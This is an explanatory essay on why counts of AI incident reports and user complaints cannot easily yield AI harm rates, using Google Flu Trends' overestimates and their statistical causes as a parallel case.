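# Google Flu Trends and the problem of estimating AI harm rates from incident reports and user complaints

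## What incident databases, complaints and harm rates measure

An AI incident database is a public collection of events in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. Editors or software compile the best-known ones, mostly from news stories. Regulators and companies also keep records of the complaints they receive from users. Both kinds of record exist mainly to help people investigate individual cases, but people often treat the totals as a measure of how much harm AI does and how fast that harm is growing. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, wrote in TIME that reports of AI incidents had risen 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed that of 2024 by October. Those figures came from the AI Incident Database (AIID), which its founder, McGregor (2026), calls "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world" in *Notes for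 the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. Yet a few months later Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, cautioned researchers not to present its counts as comparative safety rates unless they could also say how much the systems were used.

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated flu levels in a population from Google searches. Its estimates tracked doctors' figures for some years, then rose to about twice those figures. Like those searches, incident records and complaints exist because somebody chose to make them. Can counts of such records be used to estimate the rate of harm, its trend, or neither?

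### From harms to records

A harm is an adverse consequence for a person, a group, an institution, property or the environment, such as an injury, a wrongful arrest or the loss of someone's savings. Exposure is the amount of use in which a harm could have occurred. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "the opportunity for harm to occur". The harm rate is the number of harms divided by the exposure.

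A harm rate needs a unit of exposure. For a robotaxi the mile is an obvious choice, but for a chatbot one could count users or conversations, and the two can give different answers. Suppose 100 million people each hold ten conversations a month with a chatbot, and 1,000 of them come to harm. That is 10 harms per million users, or 1 per million conversations. If everyone holds twenty conversations the next month and 2,000 people come to harm, the rate per user doubles while the rate per conversation stays the same.

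The reporting probability is the chance that a harm which occurred ends up in the database or complaint file being counted. This chance is unknown, unlike a person's chance of selection in a poll that draws names at random from a full list. For example, nobody knows how likely a given voice-cloning scam is to reach a reporter, then someone who passes the story on, and then an editor who accepts it. Statisticians call this self-selection, meaning that people or events enter the data through someone's choice rather than a sampling rule.

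Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw incident count mixes the scale of use, the frequency of harm per unit of use, and the tendency of people to notice and report it. As an equation:

**recorded count = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability**

Two chatbots can have the same number of records in an incident database even if one harms users at ten times the rate of the other. If a chatbot with 200 million users harms 10 of every million in a year, it harms 2,000 people, and if 1% of those cases reach the database, they add 20 records. A rival with as many users might harm only 1 in every million, or 200 people, but if its failures attract far more attention and 10% of them reach the database, they also add 20 records.

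To estimate the harm rate, an analyst divides the recorded count by the product of the exposure and the reporting probability. Assuming a reporting probability of 1% when it is really 10% makes the estimated rate ten times too high. The exposure is often a guess as well, because companies seldom publish how many people use a given system or how many conversations they hold. Small counts also vary by chance. If harms are recorded independently of one another, a yearly count that averages 20 will often be 15 or 25.

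Changes over time multiply in the same way. A count may triple because use, danger per use, or attention tripled, or because of some combination of changes in the three. A change over the years in the probability that a harm is reported is called reporting drift, whether or not the harm itself changes.

The equation also assumes that each harm produces at most one record and that each record describes a real harm. Whether these assumptions are true depends on how a database collects and counts its records.

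### The AI Incident Database

McGregor began the work that became the AIID in late 2018, with help from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and research and civil-society groups, and a separate organisation, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it. The launch announcement, Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, names two models, aviation's records of accidents and near-accidents and the public list of known software vulnerabilities that security engineers share. Both serve to stop failures from recurring. But there was also a hope of measurement from the start. The announcement describes it as a problem that researchers could not follow AI incidents "at the population level", so that it was hard, for example, to show how the rate of incidents in policing changes.

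Anyone may submit a source, usually a news article, by filling in a form with its address, title, author, date and full text. An editor then applies a five-part test from Atherton and McGregor's guide, which requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, actual harm or a credible near miss, and adequate evidence. To judge the causal role, the editor considers whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. An event counts as a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a bank clerk stopping a customer from sending money to a voice-cloning fraudster. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not qualify, and neither does a chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on. Editors file dangers that have not yet produced an event separately, as "issues". They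 do not rule on whether each allegation is true.

In the guide, a report is one source document, and an incident is the editors' record of one event, which can include any number of reports. Ten articles about a robotaxi crash make ten reports and one incident, and a later lawsuit adds an eleventh report. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the database's holdings as more than 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, so an analyst who counted reports as incidents would have overstated the number of incidents about fourfold.

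Counting incidents avoids that problem, but one incident can harm any number of people. In November 2026 the front page of the AI Incident Database listed Incident 1824, a Taiwanese romance-scam ring that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people with voice-changing software, and Incident 1825, a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, that hit a stone wall and injured nobody. Each adds one to the total. An analyst therefore has to decide whether the harms in the equation are events or victims, because an incident count can't measure both. Incidents can also be hard to date. Paeth and colleagues describe the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when officials began using the algorithm and hard to say when the harm to the families ended, so assigning the incident to a year requires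 judgement.

Few people submit incidents to the database. By spring 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues, it had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and the rest from an unknown number of anonymous ones. Most contributors sent in an article they had come across, while some ran keyword alerts and searches. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that submissions were even more concentrated in May 2024, when four named people had supplied about half of the 657 incidents and Atherton alone had supplied 23%.

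So few people work on the database that what one of them reads can change the totals. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for February to April 2026 listed 109 new incident numbers, and he explained that he had been searching Balkan news outlets for cases the database had missed. The next edition, for May to July, lists 148, of which at least 15 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had turned to the local press after reports of manipulated videos around the country's election, and worked backwards. He warns readers that such clusters don't measure how often harm occurred in a place or a period. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021. Late additions like this are why Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, which charts AIID counts from 2012 to 2024, carries a note that the figures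 for past years keep changing.

By mid-November 2026 the numbering had reached 1828, which slightly overstates the total because editors retire a number when they merge duplicate records. About 210 of those numbers had been added since the end of July, a faster rate than in either of the two preceding quarters, but Atherton's warning applies to this acceleration as much as to Kosovo.

### The OECD's monitor

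The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, builds its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) from news articles rather than submissions, although it is developing a way to accept submissions. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the process starts with Event Registry, a news-tracking service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event into a cluster. About 1,000 clusters a day carry AI-related tags. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article in the same way, and the cluster takes the majority label, so an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are classified as hazards. Another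 model writes the title and summary. Finally, the software compares each new summary with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor, and a model judges whether they belong together.

The OECD defines an incident as an event that has led directly or indirectly to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Both categories are broad. The hazards listed for 10 November 2026 on the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* include a German official's forecast that the country may lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a proposed American ban on Chinese data-centre parts. The AIID's guide, by contrast, excludes forecasts unless a concrete event lies behind them. The OECD monitor's incidents for the same day include the Australian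 airline Qantas cutting 850 jobs as it outsourced work and adopted more AI.

The software can also split one event into several. It adds articles to an event for four days after the event first appears, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to enter as separate events. News about a single case can go on for years, through lawsuits, settlements and retrospectives. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem. The last factor in the equation is therefore the average number of records per harm here, not a probability, and it can be well above one for a much-discussed death.

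AIM is therefore much larger than the AIID. In spring 2026 it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while the AIID held 1,460 incidents. By mid-November AIM's combined total was about 18,935, roughly ten times the AIID's. The two probably draw on much the same news, so most of that gap must come from their collection rules, not from the amount of harm each one covers.

The OECD does publish one ratio, which is incidents as a share of all AI news. It notes on its front page that this share has fallen, although incidents have been getting more media attention. The denominator is news coverage, not use, so the ratio would fall if journalists wrote more about AI company share prices, even if the harm rate stayed the same. The OECD is fairly open about this. It subtitles the monitor an "automated media discourse monitor", and its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts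 the entries by whether each theme's share of coverage is rising, intermittent or declining.

### Complaints from users

News-based databases record an incident only if a journalist took an interest in it. Users can file complaints themselves, but how willing they are to do so depends a good deal on where the complaint goes.

Complaining to a regulator takes the most knowledge and effort. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission takes reports of fraud, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration takes reports of vehicle defects. The complainant has to know that the agency exists, find the form and describe what happened. The agencies organize complaints by product and type of fraud, so a complaint may not mention AI, and the victim of a telephone scam may not know that the voice was synthetic.

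In-product feedback is at the other extreme. A thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer takes one click, and most clicks probably concern answers that were merely unhelpful. The company that collects them also knows how many conversations took place, the exposure figure that outsiders lack, but it has reasons to keep both numbers private. McGregor describes user complaints, bug reports and flagged model flaws as "incident analogues", which companies gather without using the word "harm" because a written record of harm could become evidence against them in court.

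App-store reviews are public and come with a date and a star rating, but a one-star review may be about the price or a failed login. Social-media posts have no set format or recipient, and their reach depends on the platform's ranking and on who shares them. Posts can also enter incident databases. AIID editors prefer official documents and independent reporting, but they accept a first-hand post when it is the only direct evidence of an event.

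All four kinds count complaints, which can far outnumber harms. When a chatbot service goes down, thousands of people may report it within the hour. Atherton and McGregor tell AIID editors to leave out such outages unless they had serious consequences, because the number of reports shows how widespread an event was, not whether it hurt anyone. Complaints can also undercount harms when the people affected do not know that anything was done to them. The AIID's Incident 1575 concerns hiring software that allegedly scored job applicants in secret. Applicants in that position cannot complain about the scoring until somebody else discovers it.

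## Why Google Flu Trends departed from the clinical data

Google's engineers could check their weekly estimates against an independent measurement, which people who count AI incidents can seldom do. Each week, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of all visits to a network of clinics and doctors' practices that were for an influenza-like illness (ILI), defined as a fever with a cough or sore throat. The figures come out one to two weeks late, so Google built Flu Trends to estimate the current week's share from people's searches.

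### How the estimates worked

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, began with the 50 million most common search queries in the United States between 2003 and 2008, on every subject. For each query, they divided the number of searches in each state each week by the total number of Google searches there that week. The resulting "query fraction" doesn't rise merely because more people are using Google.

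For each query, their software then fitted a model that predicted a region's ILI share from that query alone. It fitted the model on three quarters of the weeks and correlated its predictions with the actual share in the remaining quarter. It did this four times in each of nine regions and averaged the 36 correlations to give the query a score.

The scoring used no medical knowledge, so a query could score well simply because people typed it more often in winter. Searches about high-school basketball reached the top 100 because the basketball season coincides with the flu season. To decide how many queries to keep, the team added them in order of score and measured how well the combined queries predicted ILI in weeks left out of the fitting. Predictions were best with 45 queries and got much worse when "oscar nominations" was added as the 81st. All 45 had some connection with flu, but only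 four were names for flu itself. Eleven concerned its complications and eight were cold and flu remedies.

Finally, the team added the 45 query fractions together into a single number, Q, and related it to I, the ILI share of doctor visits:

**logit(I) = α logit(Q) + ε**

Here logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), α is a coefficient estimated from the data, and ε is the error. The authors' copy of the paper also includes a constant, which sets the overall level. When percentages are small, the logit is close to an ordinary logarithm, so if α is near 1, doubling flu-related searches doubles the estimate. Google used the same α for every region and every week, which assumes that a given share of searches always corresponds to the same share of doctor visits.

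Ginsberg and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,152 CDC data points (128 weeks in each of nine regions) and got an average correlation of 0.90. On 42 weeks they had set aside, the average correlation was 0.97. They warned that panic among healthy people could inflate the estimates in a pandemic, and that the recall of a popular cold remedy could cause a false alarm. They also wrote that the system was not meant to replace clinical surveillance.

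### One estimate far too low, another far too high

The first large error came in the spring of 2009, within months of the launch, when a new H1N1 virus, known as swine flu, reached the United States. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) later compared Google's estimates with clinical data over ten flu seasons. For each season, it calculated the share of visits for influenza-like illness (ILI) expected without an epidemic and added up the weekly excess above that baseline. The excess for the spring wave was 10.3 percentage points in the CDC data and 0.3 in Google's, about 3% of the CDC figure. At the peak, ILI accounted for 14.3% of emergency-department visits in New York City, while Google's estimate for New York State was 1.4%.

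*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by researchers from Google and the CDC, found that people were searching less than expected for complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia. Queries about complications and their symptoms made up 48% of the search volume in the model, so the total stayed low. The query "symptoms of flu" kept tracking doctor visits well, but it was a small part of the total. People may also use different words when they fall ill in spring than in winter. Searches for "swine flu" became popular, but the model left them out because it only included queries that had matched ILI in earlier years.

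In September 2009, Google replaced the model with one fitted partly to the first wave of the pandemic. The new model used about 160 queries instead of about 40, and queries about flu symptoms rose from 8% to 69% of the model's search volume. It tracked the timing of the autumn wave closely but underestimated the excess by about a quarter, and it performed well in 2010–11.

*Google Disease Trends*, a 2013 account by Google engineers Copeland, Romano and colleagues, gives the national figures for the weeks around the peak in the winter of 2012–13. The last column below is Google's estimate divided by the CDC's.

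| Week beginning | CDC, % of visits | Google, % of visits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07 | 7.90 | 1.30 |
| 30 December 2012 | 4.65 | 8.62 | 1.85 |
| 6 January 2013 | 4.33 | 10.11 | 2.33 |
| 13 January 2013 | 4.52 | 10.56 | 2.34 |
| 20 January 2013 | 4.22 | 9.41 | 2.23 |

The estimates had been too high for more than a year before anyone paid much attention. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, a 2014 evaluation by Lazer, Kennedy and two other academics, found that they were above the CDC's figures in 100 of the 108 weeks between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013.

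Google Flu Trends did well in 2012–13 by R², the usual test of such a model. Olson and colleagues calculated a weekly R² of 0.90, but Google's estimate of the season's excess illness was 2.68 times the CDC's (73.2 percentage points against 27.3). R² measures how closely the points on a graph of one series against another lie to a straight line, however steep the line is. An estimate that was exactly three times the truth every week would have an R² of 1. In 2012–13 the slope was 1.91, so a rise of one point in the CDC's figure went with a rise of almost two in Google's.

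Google's estimates therefore had about the right shape over the season as a whole, but the wrong level. Google's series crossed the epidemic threshold eight weeks before the CDC's and peaked three weeks after it. Between the two peaks, Google's estimate rose by a third while the CDC's figure fell by a quarter, so anyone following Google's estimates week to week would have got the direction wrong when hospitals most needed to know it.

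A high correlation can also depend on very few weeks. Olson and colleagues found a national R² of 0.91 for the spring wave of 2009, even though the original model missed that wave almost entirely. Cook and colleagues reported a correlation of only 0.29 (an R² of about 0.08) for nearly the same months, but they left out two weeks around the start of May because of the enormous news coverage. Searches and doctor visits both jumped in those two weeks, which probably accounts for most of the gap.

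### The news explanation

Google blamed news coverage for its error in 2012–13. Copeland and colleagues proposed that heavy coverage of a bad flu season had led worried people to search for flu terms whether or not they were ill. Flu got a lot of attention that winter, and New York State declared a public-health emergency in January, at about the time Google's estimate peaked. Christian Stefansen, one of the engineers, wrote that early 2013 had brought "more flu-related searches in the U.S. than ever before", in a post quoted by eWeek's *Google Refining Flu Spread Methodology as Flu Season Approaches*.

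The engineers had known from the start that news coverage could drive up searches. In 2008 the New York Times printed one of the model's queries in a story about the launch, and traffic on that query rose immediately. Google kept the list of queries secret partly for that reason. It also built "spike detectors", which compared the latest search counts with past variation and removed any sudden jump. Most news-driven spikes lasted three to seven days, so the detectors looked for short ones. In 2012–13 the searches stayed high for the whole season, so the detectors did not remove them.

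Lazer and colleagues doubted that news coverage was the main cause. They pointed out that Google had measured its errors in percentage points, which makes errors look small when there is little flu. In the first week of 2012, Google's estimate was 2.86% and the CDC's figure was 1.74%. The gap was only about a fifth as large as the one a year later, but the estimate was still about 65% too high, and this was before the coverage that was supposed to explain the problem. They also criticized the chart Google offered as evidence. Google presented it as a comparison of news volume and errors from 2004 onwards, but the news data appeared to begin only in 2010. The chart therefore left out the bird-flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine-flu pandemic of 2009, when coverage was intense but the 2009 model did relatively well.

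That last objection is weaker than it looks for most of the period, because Google had fitted the 2009 model to data that included both the bird-flu winter and the first swine-flu wave, so a good match there was expected. The autumn of 2009 is better evidence, since the model was by then predicting flu levels it hadn't been fitted to. Swine flu was still a major news story, yet the estimates were too low, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that heavy coverage always raises them. News coverage may well have caused much of the surge in January 2013, but it doesn't easily explain the previous winter's errors.

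Google's repair should have helped explain why Flu Trends departed from the clinical data, but it is unclear what the repair was. Copeland and colleagues described two changes, dampening the influence of queries during unusual news coverage and giving each query its own weight. In a post a year later, Google said instead that the 2013–14 model was retrained but still used the original method.

The estimates improved after Google changed the model, but they were still inaccurate. Lazer and colleagues found that the new model's estimates were about 12% lower than the old one's in the six weeks for which they had both. In 2013–14 the estimates were above the CDC's in 23 of 31 weeks, and the estimated peak was about 30% too high. Scaling down all the old estimates could have produced the same improvement, so it is weak evidence on whether news coverage caused the errors.

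### Changes to Google Search

Lazer's team put more weight on Google's changes to its search engine. In June 2011 Google reported that it had started suggesting additional searches to users, and in February 2012 that it was returning possible diagnoses for searches on symptoms such as fever or cough. Somebody who looked up flu might follow a suggestion to search for flu treatments, which would add a second flu-related search whether or not they were ill. These extra searches would raise the estimates of a model fitted to searches from before 2011, even if flu had not increased.

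The long run of overestimates began in August 2011, which fits the timing of Google's new search suggestions. The researchers also found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with Google's errors. Google never published the list of queries in the model, so they had to infer this from a public tool that finds searches with a similar pattern. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because people worried by flu news would also look up treatments. Only someone with access to Google's logs could have tested the explanation properly, for instance by comparing users who saw the suggestions with users who did not.

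### Overfitting and an out-of-date model

With 50 million candidate queries and 1,152 data points, some queries were bound to match the CDC's figures by chance or because they were popular in winter, a problem statisticians call overfitting. A model that partly detects winter will do well as long as flu arrives in winter, so one would expect the spring wave of 2009 to expose the flaw. However, the queries that failed that spring were mostly about pneumonia and bronchitis, which are related to flu. They were poor indicators of that outbreak, and data from earlier seasons could not have revealed this.

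The best evidence on how the model worked internally comes from *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs* (Lampos, Miller and colleagues, 2015). The team, which included two members of Google's Flu Trends group and had the original search data, rebuilt the Flu Trends method, refitted it before each season, and measured how much each query contributed. Over 21 weeks from December 2011 to April 2012, when the rebuilt model's estimates were much too high, the query "rsv", which refers to a different respiratory virus, supplied 24.5% of the signal. The query "flu symptoms" supplied 17.5%, and the next largest contributor was the name of a cough medicine.

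RSV can cause a fever and a cough, so the query had some relevance to ILI. But the method added all the query fractions together before fitting, so a query's influence depended on how popular it was, not on how well it predicted doctor visits. If people began searching for RSV more often for any reason, the flu estimate went up. Lampos and colleagues compared this method with Elastic Net, which gives each query its own weight and sets most of the weights to zero. Over the 2011–12 season, the rebuilt Google model's estimates differed from the CDC's figures by an average of 33.1%, and Elastic Net's differed by 9.8%.

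Winter queries can help in an ordinary flu season because they indicate the time of year. The most accurate search-only model in the same study grouped similar queries, and for eight weeks around the peak of the 2012–13 season, 62.3% of its prediction came from a group that included "nba injury report". Information about the time of year would be useless or harmful in a pandemic that started in April.

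Google had also let the model get old. Cook and colleagues wrote in 2011 that Google would update it every year. Two years later Copeland and colleagues admitted that this had not happened, because the 2009 version had done so well in the following seasons. (In 2014 Google described the original model as "retrained just once per year", which doesn't match its engineers' account.)

Copeland and colleagues tried several alternatives to the live model on the same winter. For the week of 13 January 2013, the CDC's figure was 4.52% and the live estimate was 10.56%. The same kind of model refitted to data from 2003 to 2012 gave 8.21%, which removes about two fifths of the error. Elastic Net gave 5.82%, which removes nearly four fifths. However, Google's engineers chose these alternatives after seeing that season's errors.

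Santillana, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Can Digital Disease Detection Learn* (2014), refitted a model every week using 100 queries from Google's public tool and the CDC data that would have been available at the time. Their estimate for the 2012–13 peak was 7.7%, compared with 10.6% from Google and 6.1% from the CDC. The estimate was still too high, but refitting corrected the model once the CDC's figures arrived two weeks later. This reduced the weight on searches about how long flu takes to incubate, which a healthy but worried person might well make, and increased the weight on "flu symptoms".

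Lampos and colleagues got an even lower error. When they refit Google's original method before the 2012–13 season, its average error was only 9.5%. This is hard to reconcile with the result of the refit by Google's engineers. The two teams may have started from different sets of queries, since Lampos's team first removed any query whose correlation with ILI was below 0.5. It is therefore uncertain how much refitting alone helps, but every team that tried a fresh fit reduced the error, and giving each query its own weight reduced it further in Google's own test.

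These results show that the live model had little protection against the effects of news coverage or changes to Google Search, either of which may still have mattered. Something made people search more relative to how often they went to the doctor. The model had been fitted three years earlier and lumped all its queries together, so it turned the extra searches directly into higher flu estimates. Of the three proposed causes, the model's weakness has the most evidence behind it, because researchers could test it by running other models on the same searches. Nobody outside Google could run a comparable test on the other two.

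### Was self-selection to blame?

People chose whether to search for flu in both 2007–08 and 2012–13, so searchers were not a random sample of the population in either season. This self-selection can't by itself explain why Google Flu Trends failed, though it is a common short explanation, because the correlation with the CDC's regional figures was 0.97 in 2007–08.

A constant bias doesn't make a model like Google Flu Trends less accurate. Suppose one in every 20 people with flu symptoms searches for them, and nobody else does. By comparing searches with clinical figures, the model in effect learns to multiply by 20. It doesn't matter if the people who search are younger or more anxious than those who don't, as long as the proportion stays the same. If the proportion rises to one in ten, the estimate doubles even though the number of cases hasn't changed. The estimate also doubles if the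 proportion stays at one in 20 but reading about the flu leads as many healthy people as sick people to search.

The link between searching and illness had changed, which is the same problem as reporting drift in counts of AI incidents. For each visit to a doctor, there were fewer of the relevant searches in the spring of 2009 than the model was built on, and more in January 2013. This was possible because the searchers were self-selected. A newspaper story can change how likely a sick person is to search Google, but it can't change anyone's chance of being drawn for a probability sample, such as a random poll, although it may still affect who agrees to answer.

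The CDC's series has a weaker form of the same problem, because people also choose whether to see a doctor. Cook and colleagues cite evidence that people with fairly mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the 2009 pandemic than later, so some of the gap that spring may have come from a change in doctor visits rather than in searches. The CDC's figure is also a share of all visits, so it can rise when fewer people go to the doctor for other reasons. This probably happens at Christmas, which could explain part of the drop from 6.07% to 4.65% in the last week of December 2012.

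Many people with influenza-like illness (ILI) do not have influenza. Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues (2011), in *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States*, note that in studies that tested people with ILI during the flu season, 20% to 70% had influenza. They compared the CDC's ILI figures and Google's estimates with the share of laboratory tests that were positive for the virus between 2003 and 2008. The correlation was 0.85 for the CDC's figures and 0.72 for Google's estimates, although Google's estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the CDC's figures. Google's estimates lost accuracy at two steps, because the ILI figures only approximated influenza activity and the estimates only approximated the ILI figures.

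Google's estimates in 2013 were probably too high, rather than the CDC's too low. Many people could in principle have been ill at home and searching for advice without ever seeing a doctor. But Olson and colleagues also had data from New York City's emergency departments, which the city collects separately, and by that measure Google overstated the excess illness by a factor of 2.96. The CDC called the season moderately severe, and by traditional measures it was about as bad as 2003–04, while Google's estimates made it by far the worst in over a decade. Emergency visits also depend on people's choices, so the city's data don't rule out unrecorded illness at home, but they make it unlikely that a doubling of illness went unnoticed.

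### Combining searches with clinical data

Google's engineers used the CDC's figures to fit the model, but the model did not use them for the rest of the season. By January 2013 it was clear that the estimates for December had been too high, but the model had no way to adjust for this. Lazer and colleagues showed how much accuracy was lost as a result. A large overestimate in one week usually meant another the next week. If the estimate was four points too high two weeks ago, it is probably still several points too high today, and much of that error can be subtracted.

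Their hybrid model was a regression on Google's current estimate, the CDC's latest available figures, the size of Google's recent errors, and the week of the year. They first tested it on data from before the 2013 repair, using weeks left out of the fitting. The mean absolute error (the average size of the miss, in either direction) was 0.486 percentage points for Google alone, 0.311 for a model that used only old CDC figures and the time of year, and 0.232 for the hybrid. The hybrid's error was therefore less than half of Google's and about a quarter lower than the CDC-only model's.

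The searches contained information about flu that the CDC's figures did not yet have, even though Google's estimates were less accurate than a projection from two-week-old clinical data. The pattern was similar after the repair. Over 30 weeks of 2013–14, the errors were 0.211 for Google, 0.233 for the CDC-based model and 0.085 for the hybrid. The national differences were not statistically significant over so few weeks, but the hybrid's advantage was clear when the researchers looked at ten regions separately.

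Other teams reached the same conclusion with different methods. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* (Preis and Moat, 2014) constantly refitted a model to recent data and found that adding Google's estimates to past CDC figures cut the error by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on how much past data was used for fitting. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* (Martin, Xu and Yasui, 2014) used relative changes in the estimates instead of their level. Google's original estimates were within 10% of the CDC's figure in only 2 of the 29 weeks from 2010 to 2013 when flu was above its seasonal baseline. The corrected estimates were that close in 17 of those weeks.

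Results from Lampos and colleagues suggest that search data could be used to estimate flu rates more accurately than Google had managed. Their best search-only model, refitted before each season, had an average error of 10.8% between 2008 and 2013, compared with 20.4% for the rebuilt Google model. Projections from two-week-old CDC data had an average error of 14.3% between 2009 and 2013, and adding the best search model cut this to 7.3%. Search data would have been even more useful if the CDC data had arrived later, since projections from CDC data alone became quite unreliable once the delay reached three weeks.

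The most sympathetic reappraisal is Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*. They argue that earlier critics had judged Google against final CDC figures, which nobody had at the time. The CDC's first release each week is provisional, because some clinics report late, and it contains errors of its own. Even so, Google's mean squared error was about 2.5 times that of the first release, and this was with the disastrous 2012–13 season left out. (Squaring the errors before averaging them gives large misses extra weight.)

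Like the earlier teams, they then corrected Google's estimates with recent CDC data, which reduced the squared error by 44% overall and by 89% in 2012–13, from 5.753 to 0.617. A fairly simple correction would therefore have prevented most of the error that made Flu Trends notorious. The corrected estimates also improved forecasts of flu one to four weeks ahead.

All of these corrections require clinical data. Copeland and colleagues explained that Google could offer Flu Trends only in countries where a health agency already published ILI figures, because it needed those figures to fit the model. A country without them would benefit most from search-based estimates, but it would have no way to notice if the estimates doubled without a rise in illness.

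Google eventually adopted the approach itself, launching what it called a "brand new engine" for the 2014–15 season that took in CDC data during the season. The New York Times' *The New Thing in Google Flu Trends Is Traditional Data* (2014) linked the change to criticism of the earlier overestimates. But Kandula and Shaman found that the errors in 2014–15 were similar to those in some previous seasons and that the final model was "not a marked improvement".

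That season was also the last. Google stopped publishing current estimates in August 2015. *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (Google, 2015) said that Google would provide its search data to institutions that specialize in infectious-disease research instead of running its own website. It didn't give accuracy as a reason. From March 2007 to August 2015, Google's estimates missed the CDC's figure by an average of 0.38 percentage points. Repeating the most recent CDC figure would have missed by an average of 0.20.

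## The view that report counts cannot yield harm rates

Researchers could correct Google's flu estimates because the CDC kept publishing figures for doctor visits. No agency publishes comparable figures for AI harm in general, and some of the people who know the incident databases best doubt that their counts can support a rate. Daniel Atherton, who edits the AIID, told Booth that the world's news coverage amounts to "a fraction of the lived realities of everybody experiencing AI harms". He also attributed part of the rise in recorded incidents to closer media scrutiny. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analyses all 962 incidents in the database in March 2025, but warns that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics. The paper uses the records to study how companies and lawmakers respond to failures, not how common the failures are.

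On this view, report counts cannot yield harm rates because the probability that a harm gets reported is unknown. Suppose a database holds 20 verified cases of harm from a chatbot with 200 million users. The harm rate is 0.1 per million users if every harm reached the database, 10 per million if 1% did, and 1,000 per million if 0.01% did. The count fits all three rates equally well. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help, because they don't show how many harms went unreported.

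### Flu searches and AI reports compared

In most respects, someone who wants to estimate AI harm from reports is worse placed than Google's engineers were.

| Feature | Flu searches | AI incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | All Google searches in the same state and week | None in the databases |
| Reference series | Weekly CDC figures for nine regions | None for AI harm as a whole |
| Data for fitting a model | 1,152 regional weekly figures | A few years of totals, with nothing to fit them to |
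| Stability of the collecting instrument | Google changed its search engine | Editors change definitions, and contributors come and go |
| Effort needed to distort the result | Very many searches, on terms Google kept secret | One article and an editor's approval for each extra incident |
| Checking a single record | Outsiders can't tell whether the searcher was ill | Often possible from the linked sources |

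Google could divide the number of flu-related searches by the number of all searches. An incident database does not include the conversations, journeys or decisions in which nothing went wrong, so the analyst has to estimate the total number of uses from other sources.

The lack of a reference series is a bigger handicap, because without one an analyst can neither estimate the reporting probability nor notice when it changes. Google's error in early 2013 was apparent within weeks from the CDC's figures. If the share of AI harms that reach the AIID had doubled since 2023, the database would show twice as many incidents, and an analyst could not tell this from a doubling in harms.

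AI incident reports are also scarce for any specific kind of harm. Contributors have submitted reports to the AIID since 2019, which gives eight yearly totals, the latest incomplete. Mengesha and colleagues ran their search for chatbots and self-harm on the AIID and found two matching incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025. With numbers this small, one energetic contributor or one lawsuit naming several victims could account for much of the difference.

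The rules for what counts as an incident have also changed. In 2022, when the AIID held just over 300 incidents, McGregor, Paeth and Lam's *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* proposed the separate category for "issues" and another for "variants". Variants repeat a known incident, with the same system, causes and kind of harm. Such rules can greatly change the total. If a chatbot makes the same false accusation to a hundred users, editors could record a hundred incidents, or one incident and 99 variants. Paeth and colleagues describe guidelines that editors had developed over years as technologies and harms changed. They also planned a further change to bring "issues" into line with the OECD's "hazards".

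Editors also differ in how they apply the rules. Agarwal and Nene noted that three of the incidents they cited might not count as AI incidents under some definitions, and recommended regularly auditing the databases for consistency.

Report counts can be distorted deliberately. The AIID's editors can reject invented events, whereas Google had no such defence against insincere searches. But the editors have little reason to reject true events, so a company's critics could raise its count by submitting every real incident they can find. A company could also keep its count down by settling complaints privately. Atherton's search of the Kosovan press changed the totals too, though it was not meant to mislead.

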